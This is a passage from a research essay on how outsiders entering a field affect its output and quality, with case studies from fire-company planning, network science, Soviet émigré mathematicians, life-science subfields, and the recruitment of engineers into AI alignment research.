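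RAND's researchers checked the model against New York data, and the city acted on it. *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies* reports that in November 1972 the fire department disbanded six of its 375 companies, moved seven others, and began sending fewer companies to alarms that were probably minor. The incumbents also influenced the closures. *Why the Bronx Burned in the 1970s*, an online discussion, quotes the journalist Joe Flood's account of senior chiefs taking companies off the closure list when something was missing from the data, such as a nearby hospital or gas tanks.

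By Lee's standards this was a much better project than the San Francisco model. But travel time was only a proxy for lives and property. The analysts knew this, and Carter and Ignall discussed such proxies, and the difficulty of handling rare events like deaths, in *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970). The fire officers' union, the UFOA, objected in a paper that the analysts presumed shorter response times would save lives and property without knowing by how much. The analysts looked for closures where response times were already short, to even out response times between areas with similar hazards. A neighbourhood with many fires and many fire companies could therefore look well supplied.

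Much of the South Bronx burned during the 1970s. Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, blame the fires largely on cuts that the institute recommended, and describe its analysis as pseudoscience. In *Response to Communication on Rand-HUD Fire Models*, RAND's defenders complain that the Wallaces used an article that barely mentioned New York as an excuse to reopen an old argument. Flood also blames the fire department's decisions, but Wolfe, in *The Fires...” by Joe Flood*, accuses him of false and misleading statements. Poverty, arson and landlords who abandoned their buildings contributed to the fires too, and nobody has cleanly separated their effects from those of the closures, which accurate predictions of travel times can't do on their own.

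### What physicists added to the study of networks

Sociologists had studied social networks for decades before 1998, when Duncan Watts, trained in physics and engineering, and the mathematician Steven Strogatz published a paper on "small worlds". The name refers to the common experience of finding that a stranger knows a friend of a friend. In 1967 the psychologist Stanley Milgram had tried to show that a short chain of acquaintances could connect any two Americans.

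It is not obvious why the chains should be short, since most people's friends know one another. Imagine 1,000 people in a circle, each of whom knows only the five nearest on either side. A message to the opposite side needs 100 steps. Watts and Strogatz started with a similar pattern and replaced some randomly chosen local ties with ties to anyone in the circle. A few of these shortcuts made the average chain very short, while most people's friends still knew one another. They found the same combination in networks of film actors and in the electric power grid, although Watts pointed out in The New York Times that actors choose films and engineers build transmission lines in completely different ways.

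A year later the physicists Albert-László Barabási and Réka Albert studied the number of links each node in a network has, which they called its degree. If links form at random, most nodes have close to the average number. In the networks they examined, the fraction of nodes with *k* links fell roughly as *k* to the power −α, which is a power law. If α is 3, nodes with 10 links are eight times as common as nodes with 20, and nodes with 1,000 links are eight times as common as nodes with 2,000. They called such networks scale-free because this ratio is the same at every size. A few nodes, called hubs, have enormous numbers of links.

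Their explanation was preferential attachment: as a network grows, each new node is more likely to link to nodes that already have many links. Barabási and Albert held that the pattern appeared "independent of the system and the identity of its constituents". Physicists had good reason to find this attractive. Quanta Magazine's *Scant Evidence of Power Laws Found in Real-World Networks* (2018) explains that power laws had been central to the theory of phase transitions, which won Kenneth Wilson the Nobel Prize in 1982, and then to the study of fractals.

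### What sociologists said they already knew

Preferential attachment was at least the fifth version of an idea that César Hidalgo's review *Disconnected, fragmented, or united* (2018) traces to John Willis and Udny Yule in 1922. The review lists later versions by Herbert Simon in 1955, Robert Merton in 1968 and Derek de Solla Price in 1976. Price, who had trained as a physicist, studied which scientific papers get cited.

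In *Going the Wrong Way on a One-Way Street* (2008), Linton Freeman says that Watts and Strogatz took nothing from the social network literature except the phrase "small world". They did not cite the formal models that Harrison White published in 1970 and Ithiel de Sola Pool and Manfred Kochen published in 1978. Freeman did not object to physicists in general, and noted that Price, White and Peter Killworth had all come from physics, read the existing work and contributed to it. Watts and Strogatz instead treated a topic from social network analysis as physics, and other physicists followed them. Between 1998 and 2003, physicists published more on small worlds than social network researchers had in 45 years, and the two groups rarely cited each other.

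The sociologist Phillip Bonacich titled a 2004 review "The Invasion of the Physicists". In *Isolated social networkers*, Hargittai (2005) was irritated by physicists' paper on voting in the Eurovision Song Contest, because a sociologist had reported similar findings on Hargittai's group blog more than a year earlier.

Freeman was not neutral, since he had developed some of the measures that the physicists overlooked. Some of the neglect ended quickly. The physicist Mark Newman found betweenness, which Freeman had defined in 1977, in a standard textbook on social network analysis. A node's betweenness depends on how many of the shortest paths between other nodes pass through it. Newman used it in a 2001 paper on scientific collaboration and cited Freeman, and other physicists soon adopted it.

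### Were scale-free networks everywhere?

For years, researchers judged power laws by eye. A power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes, so they called a network scale-free if its points looked straight enough. In *Rare and everywhere* (2019), Petter Holme, who entered the field because of the early papers, calls this method inexact and prone to bias. In 2003, Jones and Handcock used statistical tests to reject some of the claims. Aaron Clauset, Cosma Shalizi and Newman published a more general and more influential procedure in 2009.

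In *Scale-free networks are rare*, Broido and Clauset (2019) applied that procedure to 928 networks, including friendships, protein interactions, roads and parts of the internet. They broke complicated networks, such as those whose links have a direction, into simpler ones and discarded any too dense or too sparse to be scale-free. For each that remained, they found the part of the upper tail that best fitted a power law and tested whether the fit was plausible. They then fitted four other curves to the same part of the data, which gave the power law an advantage because that part had been chosen to fit it.

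Only 4% of the networks met the strictest definition of scale-free, and 49% met none of the definitions. A power law was a plausible fit for 29%. The log-normal, a curve that can also have a long tail but is not scale-free, fitted as well as the power law or better in 88% of cases. Even the exponential, which allows no large hubs, fitted better than the power law in 41% of cases and worse in 33%. No social network met either of the two strictest definitions. Fungal growth networks made up 28% of the sample and none met any definition, but leaving them out raised the share meeting the strictest definition only to 5%.

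Barabási replied to an earlier draft in *Love is All You Need* (2018). He argued that nobody who knew the theory expected a pure power law, because real networks lose nodes, gain links between existing nodes and contain nodes that differ in their ability to attract links. These processes change the degree distribution in predictable ways. For about half of the networks, the tests favoured a power law with a cutoff at high degrees, which he took as confirmation of the theory. He also noted that artificial networks grown by preferential attachment never reached the strictest category, while half of the purely random ones passed one of the weaker tests.

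The objection about artificial networks has some force, but it also partly supports Broido and Clauset. If random networks can pass, the weaker categories probably contain too many networks rather than too few. In the published version, Broido and Clauset also tried a rule that let a network qualify if any one of its simplified forms did. Under that rule, artificial directed networks grown by preferential attachment reached the strictest category, as they should, but only 18% of the real networks did. The cutoff result is weaker support than Barabási suggested, because a curve with a cutoff includes the pure power law as a special case and so can never fit worse.

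Barabási's first point is harder to dismiss, and others have developed it. *True scale-free networks hidden by finite size effects* (2019) reports that many networks, when compared with smaller random samples of themselves, behave as a scale-free network of limited size should. It also reports that Ivan Voitalov and colleagues found scale-free networks "definitely not rare" when they allowed departures from the power law at low degrees. *Extended Scale-Free Networks* (2019) proposes a looser definition for similar reasons. Researchers still dispute Broido and Clauset's categories, as *Activity constraints and the emergence of non-scale-free networks* noted in 2026.

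Holme thinks there are now two camps, one that uses "scale-free" to describe what a network would become if it grew forever and another that uses it to describe the network as measured. He sees room for both, but the claim that made the idea famous was about measured networks, and that claim failed. In *Me and power laws*, Holme (2018) admits that the bluntness of the early methods was less of a problem than the way people, himself included, presented the results as statistically exact.

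The error also did harm beyond the dispute over curves. A well-known result held that even a barely infectious disease can spread widely on a scale-free network with α below 3, but this is strictly true only of infinite networks. Broido and Clauset add that because so many people worked on scale-free patterns, less is known about how other patterns arise. They do find strong evidence for preferential attachment in citation networks, where Price had proposed it.

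### Shannon's warning

Claude Shannon of Bell Labs founded information theory in 1948 and saw a similar rush begin in the 1950s, as people applied the theory to psychology, biology and birdsong. *TMI*, a chapter of the Shannon biography *A Mind at Play*, says that mentioning the theory was often a shortcut to research money. In *The Early Days of Information Theory*, John Pierce (1973) judged that most papers published on the subject through 1950 had nothing to do with Shannon's work.

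In 1955 the chairman of the radio engineers' group on information theory asked members whether they should expand into fields such as management, biology and linguistics. Shannon answered the next year in an editorial, "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had perhaps "been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". He feared that its prosperity could collapse overnight when people found that a few exciting words did not solve their problems. He expected many of its concepts to prove useful in other fields, but wrote that showing this was "not a trivial matter of translating words to a new domain" and would take slow work with hypotheses and experiments. He asked his colleagues to publish a few first-rate papers instead of many half-finished ones.

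Jelinek's speech group at IBM later did roughly what Shannon had asked. They applied information theory to a new field, used it to make predictions, and counted the words their program got wrong.

### What the newcomers brought

Physicists and engineers can fairly reply that social network researchers had known about small worlds for decades without showing that power grids and film casts shared the same structure. According to Holme, the papers of 1998 and 1999 helped unite researchers from different backgrounds in one field and attracted many young scientists to it. Physics Today's *The physics of networks* lists food webs, computer viruses and human language among the subjects that people now study as networks.

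The attention also benefited the sociologists' ideas. After Newman introduced betweenness to physics, biologists used it, with some success, to look for the few parts of a protein that are critical to its folding. Freeman found that physics and biology soon produced more papers on centrality, the family of measures that includes betweenness, than social network analysis did. Some applications did not hold up. For example, a 2001 study of yeast found that proteins with many links were more likely to be essential to the cell, but later work showed that gaps in the data cast doubt on this finding.

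Newcomers also helped to correct each other's mistakes, so the correction, though slow, did not have to come from the sociologists. Newman was one of the three researchers behind the 2009 test, and Baruch Barzel, in *Spherical cows are rare*, credits Clauset with moving network scientists from judging graphs by eye to using proper statistics.

### When engineering methods transfer

Engineering methods work best when people can state the goal as a measurable quantity. Speech recognition researchers could count the words a program got right, and phage researchers could count plaques. Nobody had a similar measure of how good a city was. The New York fire project had a number, but it measured something other than what people ultimately cared about. A team that improves such a number may not notice when the outcome people care about stops improving with it.

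The time it takes to discover a mistake also matters. Mills's survey exposed the errors in Ryle's within about two years because both covered the same sky. Forrester's forecasts covered fifty years, so checking them against events would take much longer. Network scientists could have checked their power laws much sooner, since they had the data and statisticians had suitable tests. But mistaking a log-normal network for a power law caused no obvious failure, such as a missile missing its target.

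Newcomers who read the existing work avoid some of this trouble. Price, White and Newman read it and still produced something new. Ignorance can occasionally help, as it may have helped Mills, but he then spent years learning astronomy. Reading also helps only if the field has reliable work to read. Newman could learn what he needed from a textbook, but the analysts who went into city planning found no tested theory of how cities grow. Lee thought the planners' own methods for long-range planning also needed to change radically.

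## What happens to output and quality when outsiders enter a field?

Historians cannot observe how computational linguistics would have developed without the speech engineers. Economists have come closer to this kind of comparison by studying accidents, such as the fall of a government or the early death of a famous scientist, that changed who worked on some subjects but not on similar ones. If both sets of subjects were developing similarly beforehand, the accident is the most likely cause of any later difference between them.

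### Soviet mathematicians in America

For decades Soviet mathematicians had little contact with the West. In 1936 Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow mathematician, was accused in a political campaign of saving his main results for foreign journals, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. Soviet and American mathematicians came to specialise in different areas. In the late 1980s Soviet mathematicians wrote 1.4 papers on integral equations for every American one, but only 0.06 papers on statistics for every American one. After the Soviet Union collapsed, about 1,050 of its mathematicians emigrated, 336 of them to the United States.

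Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, used these differences to study how the Soviet arrivals affected American mathematicians. They scored each American on how closely their pre-1990 papers matched the Soviet mix of fields, then compared how the output of high and low scorers changed after 1992. The low scorers, who worked on subjects the Soviets had neglected, were the comparison group.

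The émigrés added only about 1% to the number of mathematicians in the United States, but between 1992 and 2008 they published an average of 27 papers each, compared with seven for the average American mathematician. In the ten most Soviet fields, émigrés soon wrote about 12% of the papers published in the United States, compared with less than 4% in the ten most American fields.

The Soviet mathematicians also brought new ideas. Persi Diaconis of Harvard had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. He then asked a Soviet visitor, Nicolai Reshetikhin, and learned that mathematicians in the Soviet Union had done a lot of work on such problems. The share of American citations that went to Soviet papers roughly tripled after 1990.

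Yet the Americans who were best placed to use these ideas published less. Going by their earlier records, the quarter of them whose work was most like the Soviets' should have published 5,062 papers a year between 1992 and 1999, but they published 4,015. The number of their papers in the top 10% by citations fell by nearly a fifth. Those in this group who wrote papers with an émigré produced about as many highly cited papers as before.

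Borjas and Doran also give a larger figure, a fall in output of about a third, but it applies to an American whose work matched the Soviet mix perfectly. On their scale a perfect match scores 1, and the average American doctoral supervisor scored 0.09.

The chance of stopping publishing rose mainly among American mathematicians with less than ten years' experience. At universities that hired an émigré, younger mathematicians became about ten percentage points more likely to move to another, usually weaker, institution, while older ones became no more likely to leave.

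The newcomers' work replaced other people's instead of adding to it, which economists call crowding out. Americans as a whole published about 600 fewer papers a year than predicted from their records, and the émigrés published about 370. The total was therefore slightly below the prediction. A second estimate, running to 2008, puts it slightly above, but both differences could be due to chance.

The main reason seems to be that the number of jobs hardly changed. Doctorate-granting American departments employed 6,008 full-time mathematicians with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. Harvard's president and the head of its mathematics department asked 54 foundations for money to help Soviet mathematicians settle in American departments, and all refused.

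Competition for journal space mattered too. Borjas and Doran repeated the analysis for 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés settled, but also where mathematicians already published in international journals. Those mathematicians now had to compete for space with Soviets who had stayed at home. The comparison covers few countries and fits much better for the ten largest than for all 26.

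Paper and citation counts may miss some of the loss. A proof stays true, so later mathematicians might have built an important theorem on a modest one that a displaced mathematician never published. The Americans in the comparison group, whose work was least like the Soviets', published about 350 more papers a year than expected from their records, so part of the gap between the groups comes from that group's gains.

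### Which topics the Americans moved toward

*Cognitive Mobility* (Borjas and Doran, 2015), a second study of the same event, examined whether American mathematicians moved toward the Soviet newcomers' fields or away from them. Changing fields takes time, so a mathematician will do it only if the benefit justifies that time. If the new ideas had helped people more than the competition hurt them, Americans should have moved into the Soviet fields.

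After the Soviet Union collapsed, American mathematicians moved out of the ten fields that had been most popular there. Borjas and Doran classified each American by the field of his or her first paper. Those who had started in one of the ten Soviet fields wrote 30–35% of their later papers outside them before the collapse, and about 50% by 2005. Those who had started elsewhere wrote about 20% of their later papers in the Soviet fields, and this share hardly changed. Newcomers to the profession also avoided the Soviet fields, which accounted for 33% of American mathematicians' first papers in 1989 and about 22% in 2007.

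Much of this shift also happened in countries that received fewer émigrés. Adjusted for experience and other differences, the likelihood of writing on other subjects rose by 9 percentage points among mathematicians outside the United States who had started in Soviet fields, and by 12 or 13 points among their American counterparts. Competition in international journals or a worldwide change in mathematical fashion could explain the shift abroad, so only the difference of about three points is good evidence for the effect of the extra émigrés in America.

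Americans who had started in a Soviet field took longer to move out of it after 1992. The typical gap between their first paper outside the Soviet fields and the paper before it rose from 2.3 years to 5.1. Some may have needed the time to learn a new subject, but others may have changed subject because they could no longer get their old work published, and we can't tell the two apart from the data.

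The most prolific Americans, roughly the top 1%, mostly stayed in their subjects. They could change subject more quickly than others, so the difficulty of switching does not explain why they stayed. Borjas and Doran think they probably gained enough from the émigrés' ideas to make up for the competition.

This evidence gives some reason to doubt that an influx narrows a field, because newcomers who crowded into some subjects drove incumbents toward others. In a preparadigmatic field, engineers who took up tractable problems might likewise push some incumbents toward foundational ones. But the American mathematicians moved to subjects that already had their own journals and jobs. Incumbents without such subjects to move to might instead take up the same problems as the engineers or leave the field.

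### What outsiders do after a leading scientist dies

The physicist Max Planck thought that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) tested a version of this idea on 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003, at an average age of 61, while still doing research.

For each paper a star had published as head of a laboratory in the last five years of life, they used an algorithm from PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database, to find other papers on the same topic. The algorithm compares subject keywords, titles and abstracts, and does not use citations or collaborations. This gave them 3,076 small subfields, which averaged about 76 papers each when the star died.

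They compared these with 31,142 subfields built in the same way around stars who were still alive. One of the 3,076, for example, begins with a 1998 *Science* paper on yeast by Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003. One of its controls begins with a paper on hepatitis C by Alan Perelson, published in the same journal that year. The two sets of subfields had been growing at similar rates before the deaths.

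After a star died, papers by the star's former collaborators fell by 21% relative to the controls, and papers by everyone else rose by 9%. Within about five years the rise had made up for the fall. Among the papers by everyone else, the number that ranked in the most-cited 1% of all papers from their year rose by about 38%, while the number in the less-cited three-quarters hardly changed.

Most of the growth came from people who had published little or nothing in the subfield before, usually established scientists from elsewhere. They worked on its central topics but drew on newer research and cited more work from outside it. Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that these newcomers overturned the subfield's accepted ideas, and instead describe many small changes of direction.

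Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed out of a star's subfield because they were reluctant to challenge a dominant figure. Papers by non-collaborators rose by about 13% in subfields that lost one of the more highly cited stars, compared with about 4% in subfields that lost a less cited one, and the smaller rise could be due to chance. Few of the stars appear to have kept outsiders out by controlling access to money or publication. Only three of the 452 had sat on a grant panel of the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of this research, in their last five years, and another three had edited a journal.

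Former collaborators may have kept outsiders out more effectively than the stars themselves did. After a highly cited star died, outsiders' papers in the subfield rose by about 14% if few or none of the star's collaborators had served on grant panels, but did not detectably rise if more of them had. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often when a subfield's researchers mostly worked with one another. This evidence is weaker than the main result, because stars die almost at random but collaborators do not join grant panels at random, and several of the differences are small enough to be due to chance.

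Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings beyond the life sciences, where most people work in small, fairly separate subfields. A 9% rise is also far smaller than a sudden influx. It is unclear whether science as a whole gained, since the outsiders might have written equally good papers in the subfields they came from.

### When a tool becomes cheap

Expensive tools can keep outsiders out of a field as effectively as people can. In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a sensor that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Within days hackers had found a way to use it for other purposes, which Microsoft had not planned. This unexpectedly let researchers track movement at a small fraction of the previous cost.

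Teodoridis (2018), in *Understanding Team Knowledge Production*, used the hack to study how the price of a technology affects who joins a research team. Motion sensing had been expensive enough that a team did best to include a specialist in it. After the hack, teams relied less on these specialists and brought in more specialists from other areas, who joined by working with generalists. Teodoridis uses "generalist" for a researcher whose knowledge spans several areas and who can therefore understand enough of both the tool and the outsider's subject to connect them. A generalist engineer with no training in the field could handle the tool but might not be able to make that connection.

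A doctor who studies how patients walk might once have needed a laboratory full of cameras and an expert to run them. With a cheap sensor, the doctor may need only a colleague who can write some software and knows roughly what doctors want to measure. Similarly, the plaque assay let physicists in phage research count viruses after a few weeks' training.

The Kinect shows how a cheap tool can reduce the value of incumbents' skills even when few people enter the field. But a change in who joins a team does not show that its research improved. The sensor also replaces only one kind of expertise, because it can measure how a knee moved but cannot determine whether the movement matters medically.

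### The pivot penalty

When outsiders enter a new area, their work usually has less impact than work closer to what they did before. *The pivot penalty in research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) calls this loss the pivot penalty. It measures how far a researcher has moved by comparing the journals a new paper cites with those the researcher's earlier papers cited. The score is 0 if the two mixes of journals are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

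According to Nature Asia (2025), Hill and colleagues' main analysis covered 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.7 million American patents from 1985 to 2015. The further researchers moved from their earlier work, the harder they found it to get published, the fewer citations they received, and the less likely they were to write one of the 5% most-cited papers. Patents followed a similar pattern. Hill and colleagues found this penalty across fields, at every career stage, and among both more and less productive researchers. They also conclude that adapting to new subjects is getting harder.

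The COVID-19 pandemic provided a natural test because it gave people from many fields a reason to change subject at the same time. Papers on COVID-19 generally had a high impact because demand for information was high, but those by researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject had much less. Times Higher Education's *Scientists face 'pivot penalty' for changing research focus* (2025) reports that even the extreme interest in COVID-19 did not make up for the citations researchers lost by switching.

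Outside the pandemic, researchers choose when to move, and those who move may differ from those who stay. Some may leave because their old work is going badly. A referee, in *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), adds that unfamiliar work may take longer to be recognized, that journals' preferences may have changed, and that the analysis includes too little about the benefits of moving. Journals are also a rough measure of how far researchers move, because two journals can cover the same subject.

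The penalty for changing fields appears before people have a reputation to lose. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) reports that applicants to doctoral programmes do worse when they apply outside their own discipline. The penalty was about three-quarters smaller for applicants with a recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline, though the evidence for this is only suggestive. Those who changed discipline and enrolled were less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptional research, so the study offers little support for the hope that a few brilliant outsiders will make up for the others' difficulties.

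### What racing does to quality

Crowding can lower quality even when everyone involved is an expert. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein, who also worked on the pivot study, examined this in a 2025 paper on structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Researchers deposit their structures in a public database, the Protein Data Bank, along with measures of quality such as how fine the detail is and how well the structure fits the data, so Hill and Stein could judge quality without counting citations.

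A team with a rough protein structure must decide when to publish. Another few months of work would improve it, but a rival might publish first and take most of the credit. The risk is greatest for the most important proteins, because they attract the most teams. Hill and Stein estimated how important each structure would have seemed before anyone solved it. They found that the more promising structures attracted more competition, and that teams finished them faster and at lower quality.

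Promising proteins might simply be harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at scientists whose jobs gave them less reason to care about publishing first. Among them, the link between a protein's promise and poorer work was weaker, which suggests that racing explains at least part of the link. This evidence is less convincing than evidence from a sudden shock would be, because the two groups may differ in other ways.

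Researchers can race to solve a problem only if they agree that it matters and on what counts as solving it, as structural biologists do with protein structures. Such agreement is rare on foundational problems in a preparadigmatic field, so an influx of outsiders is more likely to start races over tractable problems, where several teams may have the same idea within months.

### When newcomers add and when they displace

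Soviet mathematicians added little to the total output of mathematics when they entered the field, but outsiders in the life sciences brought highly cited work to subfields whose star scientist had died. One difference is that the mathematicians arrived while the incumbents still held their jobs, whereas a star's death left a gap. After a death, the star's former collaborators received a smaller share of grants and outsiders received a larger one. Both results are consistent with money, jobs and readers' attention being limited, and with newcomers doing best when an incumbent no longer takes up those resources.

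More money can relieve a shortage of jobs but not of readers' attention. Chu and Evans found that large fields keep citing the same famous papers, which suggests that attention can be scarce even in a well-funded field. Supervision can be scarce too, as it may be in alignment, which has few research leads.

The pivot penalty and the success of outsiders after a star's death can both be true, because the two studies count different things. Suppose outsiders write 100 papers in a new field and three become hits, but they would have had five hits if they had stayed in their old fields. A study of the new field would show a gain of three hits, while a study of the outsiders would show a loss of two. An influx can therefore help the field that receives it while wasting some of the newcomers' talent.

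The outsiders in the study by Azoulay and colleagues may also have entered subfields close to their own. These subfields had perhaps a few dozen papers each, and many of the outsiders probably came from neighbouring parts of the life sciences with similar methods. A software engineer who enters a field that argues about the nature of goals is moving further from their original work.

Contact with people who know the field seems to reduce the losses on both sides. Americans who wrote papers with émigrés kept up their output of highly cited work, doctoral applicants did better with a recommendation from someone in the new discipline, and generalists helped outside specialists join motion-sensing teams. But capable people find collaborators and supporters more easily, which could explain part of the pattern. Working with others also does not remove the pivot penalty, which Hill and colleagues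 found across different forms of collaboration.

### Why clear measures make these fields poor guides

In each of these studies, most of the newcomers shared the incumbents' basic standards or entered a field that had settled ones. Any competent mathematician could check a Soviet proof by the same standards as an American one. When émigrés took jobs and journal pages from Americans, their papers were therefore probably about as good as those they replaced. In a preparadigmatic field, which lacks settled standards, editors and employers might prefer the newcomers' work because it looked more like what other fields publish. Counting papers would not show whether the field had benefited from the change.

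Citations would be little help in judging quality in a young field where engineers from outside outnumber everyone else. The engineers could dominate the field's rankings by citing one another, and a study of pivots might then find no penalty for changing fields, because the people doing the citing would have come from the same field. Azoulay and colleagues ranked papers against all of biomedical research, so a few outsiders in a small subfield could not have lifted their own papers into the top 1% this way.

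The true penalty could also be smaller in a preparadigmatic field. Much of it presumably comes from not knowing what the field has already learned, and a preparadigmatic field has less reliable knowledge to learn. But incumbents may know of failed approaches that they never wrote down, and engineers would then repeat them. Whether ignorance hurts newcomers more or less than usual depends on how much of the incumbents' knowledge is sound.

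Rushed work is also harder to detect in a field that has no standard measure of quality. Hill and Stein could tell that rushed protein structures were worse because the database records how well each one fits the data. Without such a measure, a rushed experiment may look as good as a careful one until someone tries to build on it.

Borjas and Doran caution that universities have tenure and a fairly fixed demand for staff, and that the same influx might have had very different effects in a more competitive labour market. A young field that grows because companies or donors are paying for it can create jobs as people arrive. Newcomers would then push fewer incumbents out of their posts, though the field might still have too few supervisors and readers.

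Removing gatekeepers may do little to help a preparadigmatic field. The outsiders who entered fields after a star scientist's death brought ideas that had probably been available for some time, but which the star had discouraged. Whitley's account of loosely organised fields suggests that they have few such authorities and that outsiders can enter whenever they like. The exception would be a small field that depends on one or two funders, because their views about which problems matter could deter people as effectively as a star's.

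## How have engineers already changed alignment research?

In late 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, counted only four teams dedicated to technical alignment research: itself, a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and the safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. MIRI was the oldest of the four and was trying to hire engineers.

### MIRI's engineers

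MIRI had mostly worked on agent foundations, a kind of conceptual alignment research that uses mathematics to study how an idealised agent would reason and make decisions. The only way MIRI had known to speed up this work was to hire an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI (2017) then announced that it wanted to try out some ideas in working software and was looking for exceptional software engineers.

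MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), published under the name of its director, Nate Soares, explained that MIRI was recruiting engineers because some of its staff had found research directions in which they thought a good engineer's work would lead to progress. Applicants had to be about as capable as a top programmer at Google, but they did not need a doctorate, a background in machine learning or research experience.

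The engineers were to build programs that tested the researchers' intuitions. The aim was still "deconfusion", MIRI's term for becoming able to think about a subject such as optimisation without lapsing into nonsense. MIRI expected AI built on the same principles as the neural networks of the time to be too opaque to align, so it looked for a different foundation for AI and mostly did not work on existing systems. The engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, a programming language closely tied to mathematical logic. They could find out within minutes whether a program passed Haskell's checks, but they had no equally quick way to tell whether it had made anyone less confused about alignment.

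MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private, partly because a better understanding of alignment might help others build more powerful AI. It accepted that this would make recruiting harder and deprive it of useful outside criticism.

MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight research staff in two years and that a ninth would soon bring the team to 20. It found most of its recruits through four-and-a-half-day workshops for computer scientists, and ran eight of them that year. But progress was slower than Soares had expected, and he was disappointed by how much time he had spent sorting out his own concepts.

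A year later Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he could not say whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. Some staff left because MIRI was moving away from the work that suited them. The public research MIRI found most interesting that year was two new mathematical frameworks, one for thinking about agents and one for reasoning when the truth may not be among the hypotheses the reasoner can consider.

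MIRI later described its research from 2017 to 2020 as "engineering-heavy". Because the results stayed private, outsiders cannot tell which of Soares's explanations is right. The newcomers made up almost half of the research team by early 2020, but they did not turn MIRI toward tractable problems. The existing researchers had chosen the problems before hiring anyone, and they looked for people who shared their taste. The engineers also had no contest to win, unlike the speech engineers who entered computational linguistics.

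### GPT-3 and the demand for engineers

In May 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that did surprisingly well at a wide range of tasks. The following year Andy Jones, an engineer at the AI company Anthropic, argued that GPT-3 had given alignment an empirical subfield. Until then, he wrote, researchers could only predict what might go wrong with advanced AI. If GPT-3 already had some of the same faults, researchers could study them, and a fix that worked on GPT-3 might also work on future dangerous systems. The argument is weaker for faults that appear only in much more capable systems, since experiments on GPT-3 would not reveal them.

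The experiments needed engineers because they ran on custom software of hundreds of thousands or even millions of lines, and few people in AI safety had learned to manage programs of that size. Jones reported that Anthropic's safety work was short of great engineers above all, and that several other safety organisations felt the same. As a test for applicants, he suggested asking whether they could, with a few weeks' work, add a feature to a major machine learning library or fix a serious bug in one. He also wanted them to have thought carefully about AI and the future, but did not require experience of alignment research.

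Jones was recruiting for his employer, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. But he also wrote that experiments should never be the whole of the field.

He also said that engineers' work had changed. Traditionally, a researcher builds a rough prototype and an engineer then makes it work properly. With large language models, even the prototype took serious engineering, and Anthropic no longer drew a firm line between the two jobs. Engineers hired on these terms help decide what to try next, so they have more influence over a field than technicians usually have.

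Empirical alignment research began before GPT-3. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026), a dataset of 323 events in the field's history, includes a 2017 paper by Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others on training AI systems from human preferences. People compare pairs of outputs, and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. This grew into reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), now a standard way to train chatbots. People were also recruiting engineers before GPT-3. MIRI's *December 2018 Newsletter* (2018) links to a podcast on how machine learning engineers could get into AI safety.

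### From a bootcamp to company fellowships

Many programmers wanted to join the field, and some of those who replied to Jones had been trying for years. But employers wanted very good engineers who had experience with numerical software and with programs that run across many computers.

Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021, set out to train more people. Its *Apply to the ML for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB) in Berkeley* (2021) offered three weeks of teaching by engineers from alignment organisations, beginning in January 2022. Buck Shlegeris, one of the course's two designers, had previously recruited engineers for MIRI. Redwood expected to take about 20 people, but about 500 applied. It made room for 30 and still turned away many applicants who seemed promising.

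Redwood Research's *Apply to the second iteration of the ML for Alignment Bootcamp* reports that 28 people took part in the first bootcamp and that several of them were working full-time on alignment within a few months. The second bootcamp, in August 2022, had about 40 places. Redwood Research had no plans for a third, but other groups adopted its curriculum. Cambridge AI Safety Hub's *Apply to the Cambridge ML for Alignment Bootcamp (CaMLAB)* describes a two-week version for people who knew some Python and linear algebra but no machine learning.

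Longer programmes developed alongside the bootcamps. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator (ARENA) is a course of about five weeks in London. According to *Programs Directory*, a personal guide to such programmes, it aims to turn people with basic coding skills into research engineers. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS) pairs newcomers with senior researchers, and accepted about 5% of applicants for summer 2026. AI companies now run their own fellowships. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants*, a post that sorts programmes by how prepared applicants need to be, puts Anthropic's and OpenAI's fellowships in the most competitive group, along with MATS.

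Anthropic has taken more than 200 fellows since early 2025 for four months each, or about 67 years of full-time work in total. Over 65% of them have published research from their fellowship, and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company full-time. These figures do not measure how much the fellowship itself contributed, because people who win such a competitive place might have entered the field anyway.

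In Anthropic's fellowship, mentors propose projects, and fellows choose among them and help shape them. Garg (2026), in *AI safety research landscape through the lens of fellowships*, collected the projects offered by four other programmes, including MATS, and describes such projects as senior researchers' bets on what the next generation should work on. If fellowships narrow the field, the senior researchers who propose the projects are at least partly responsible.

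cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026) notes that most programmes for outsiders require neither a doctorate nor publications in machine learning. But competition favours people who have them. By one informal estimate, the typical person who gets into a top fellowship has already been first author of a paper at a leading machine learning conference, or has done something equivalent. If so, the most selective programmes now take mainly trained machine learning researchers, and the generalist engineers whom Jones was looking for have to start lower down.

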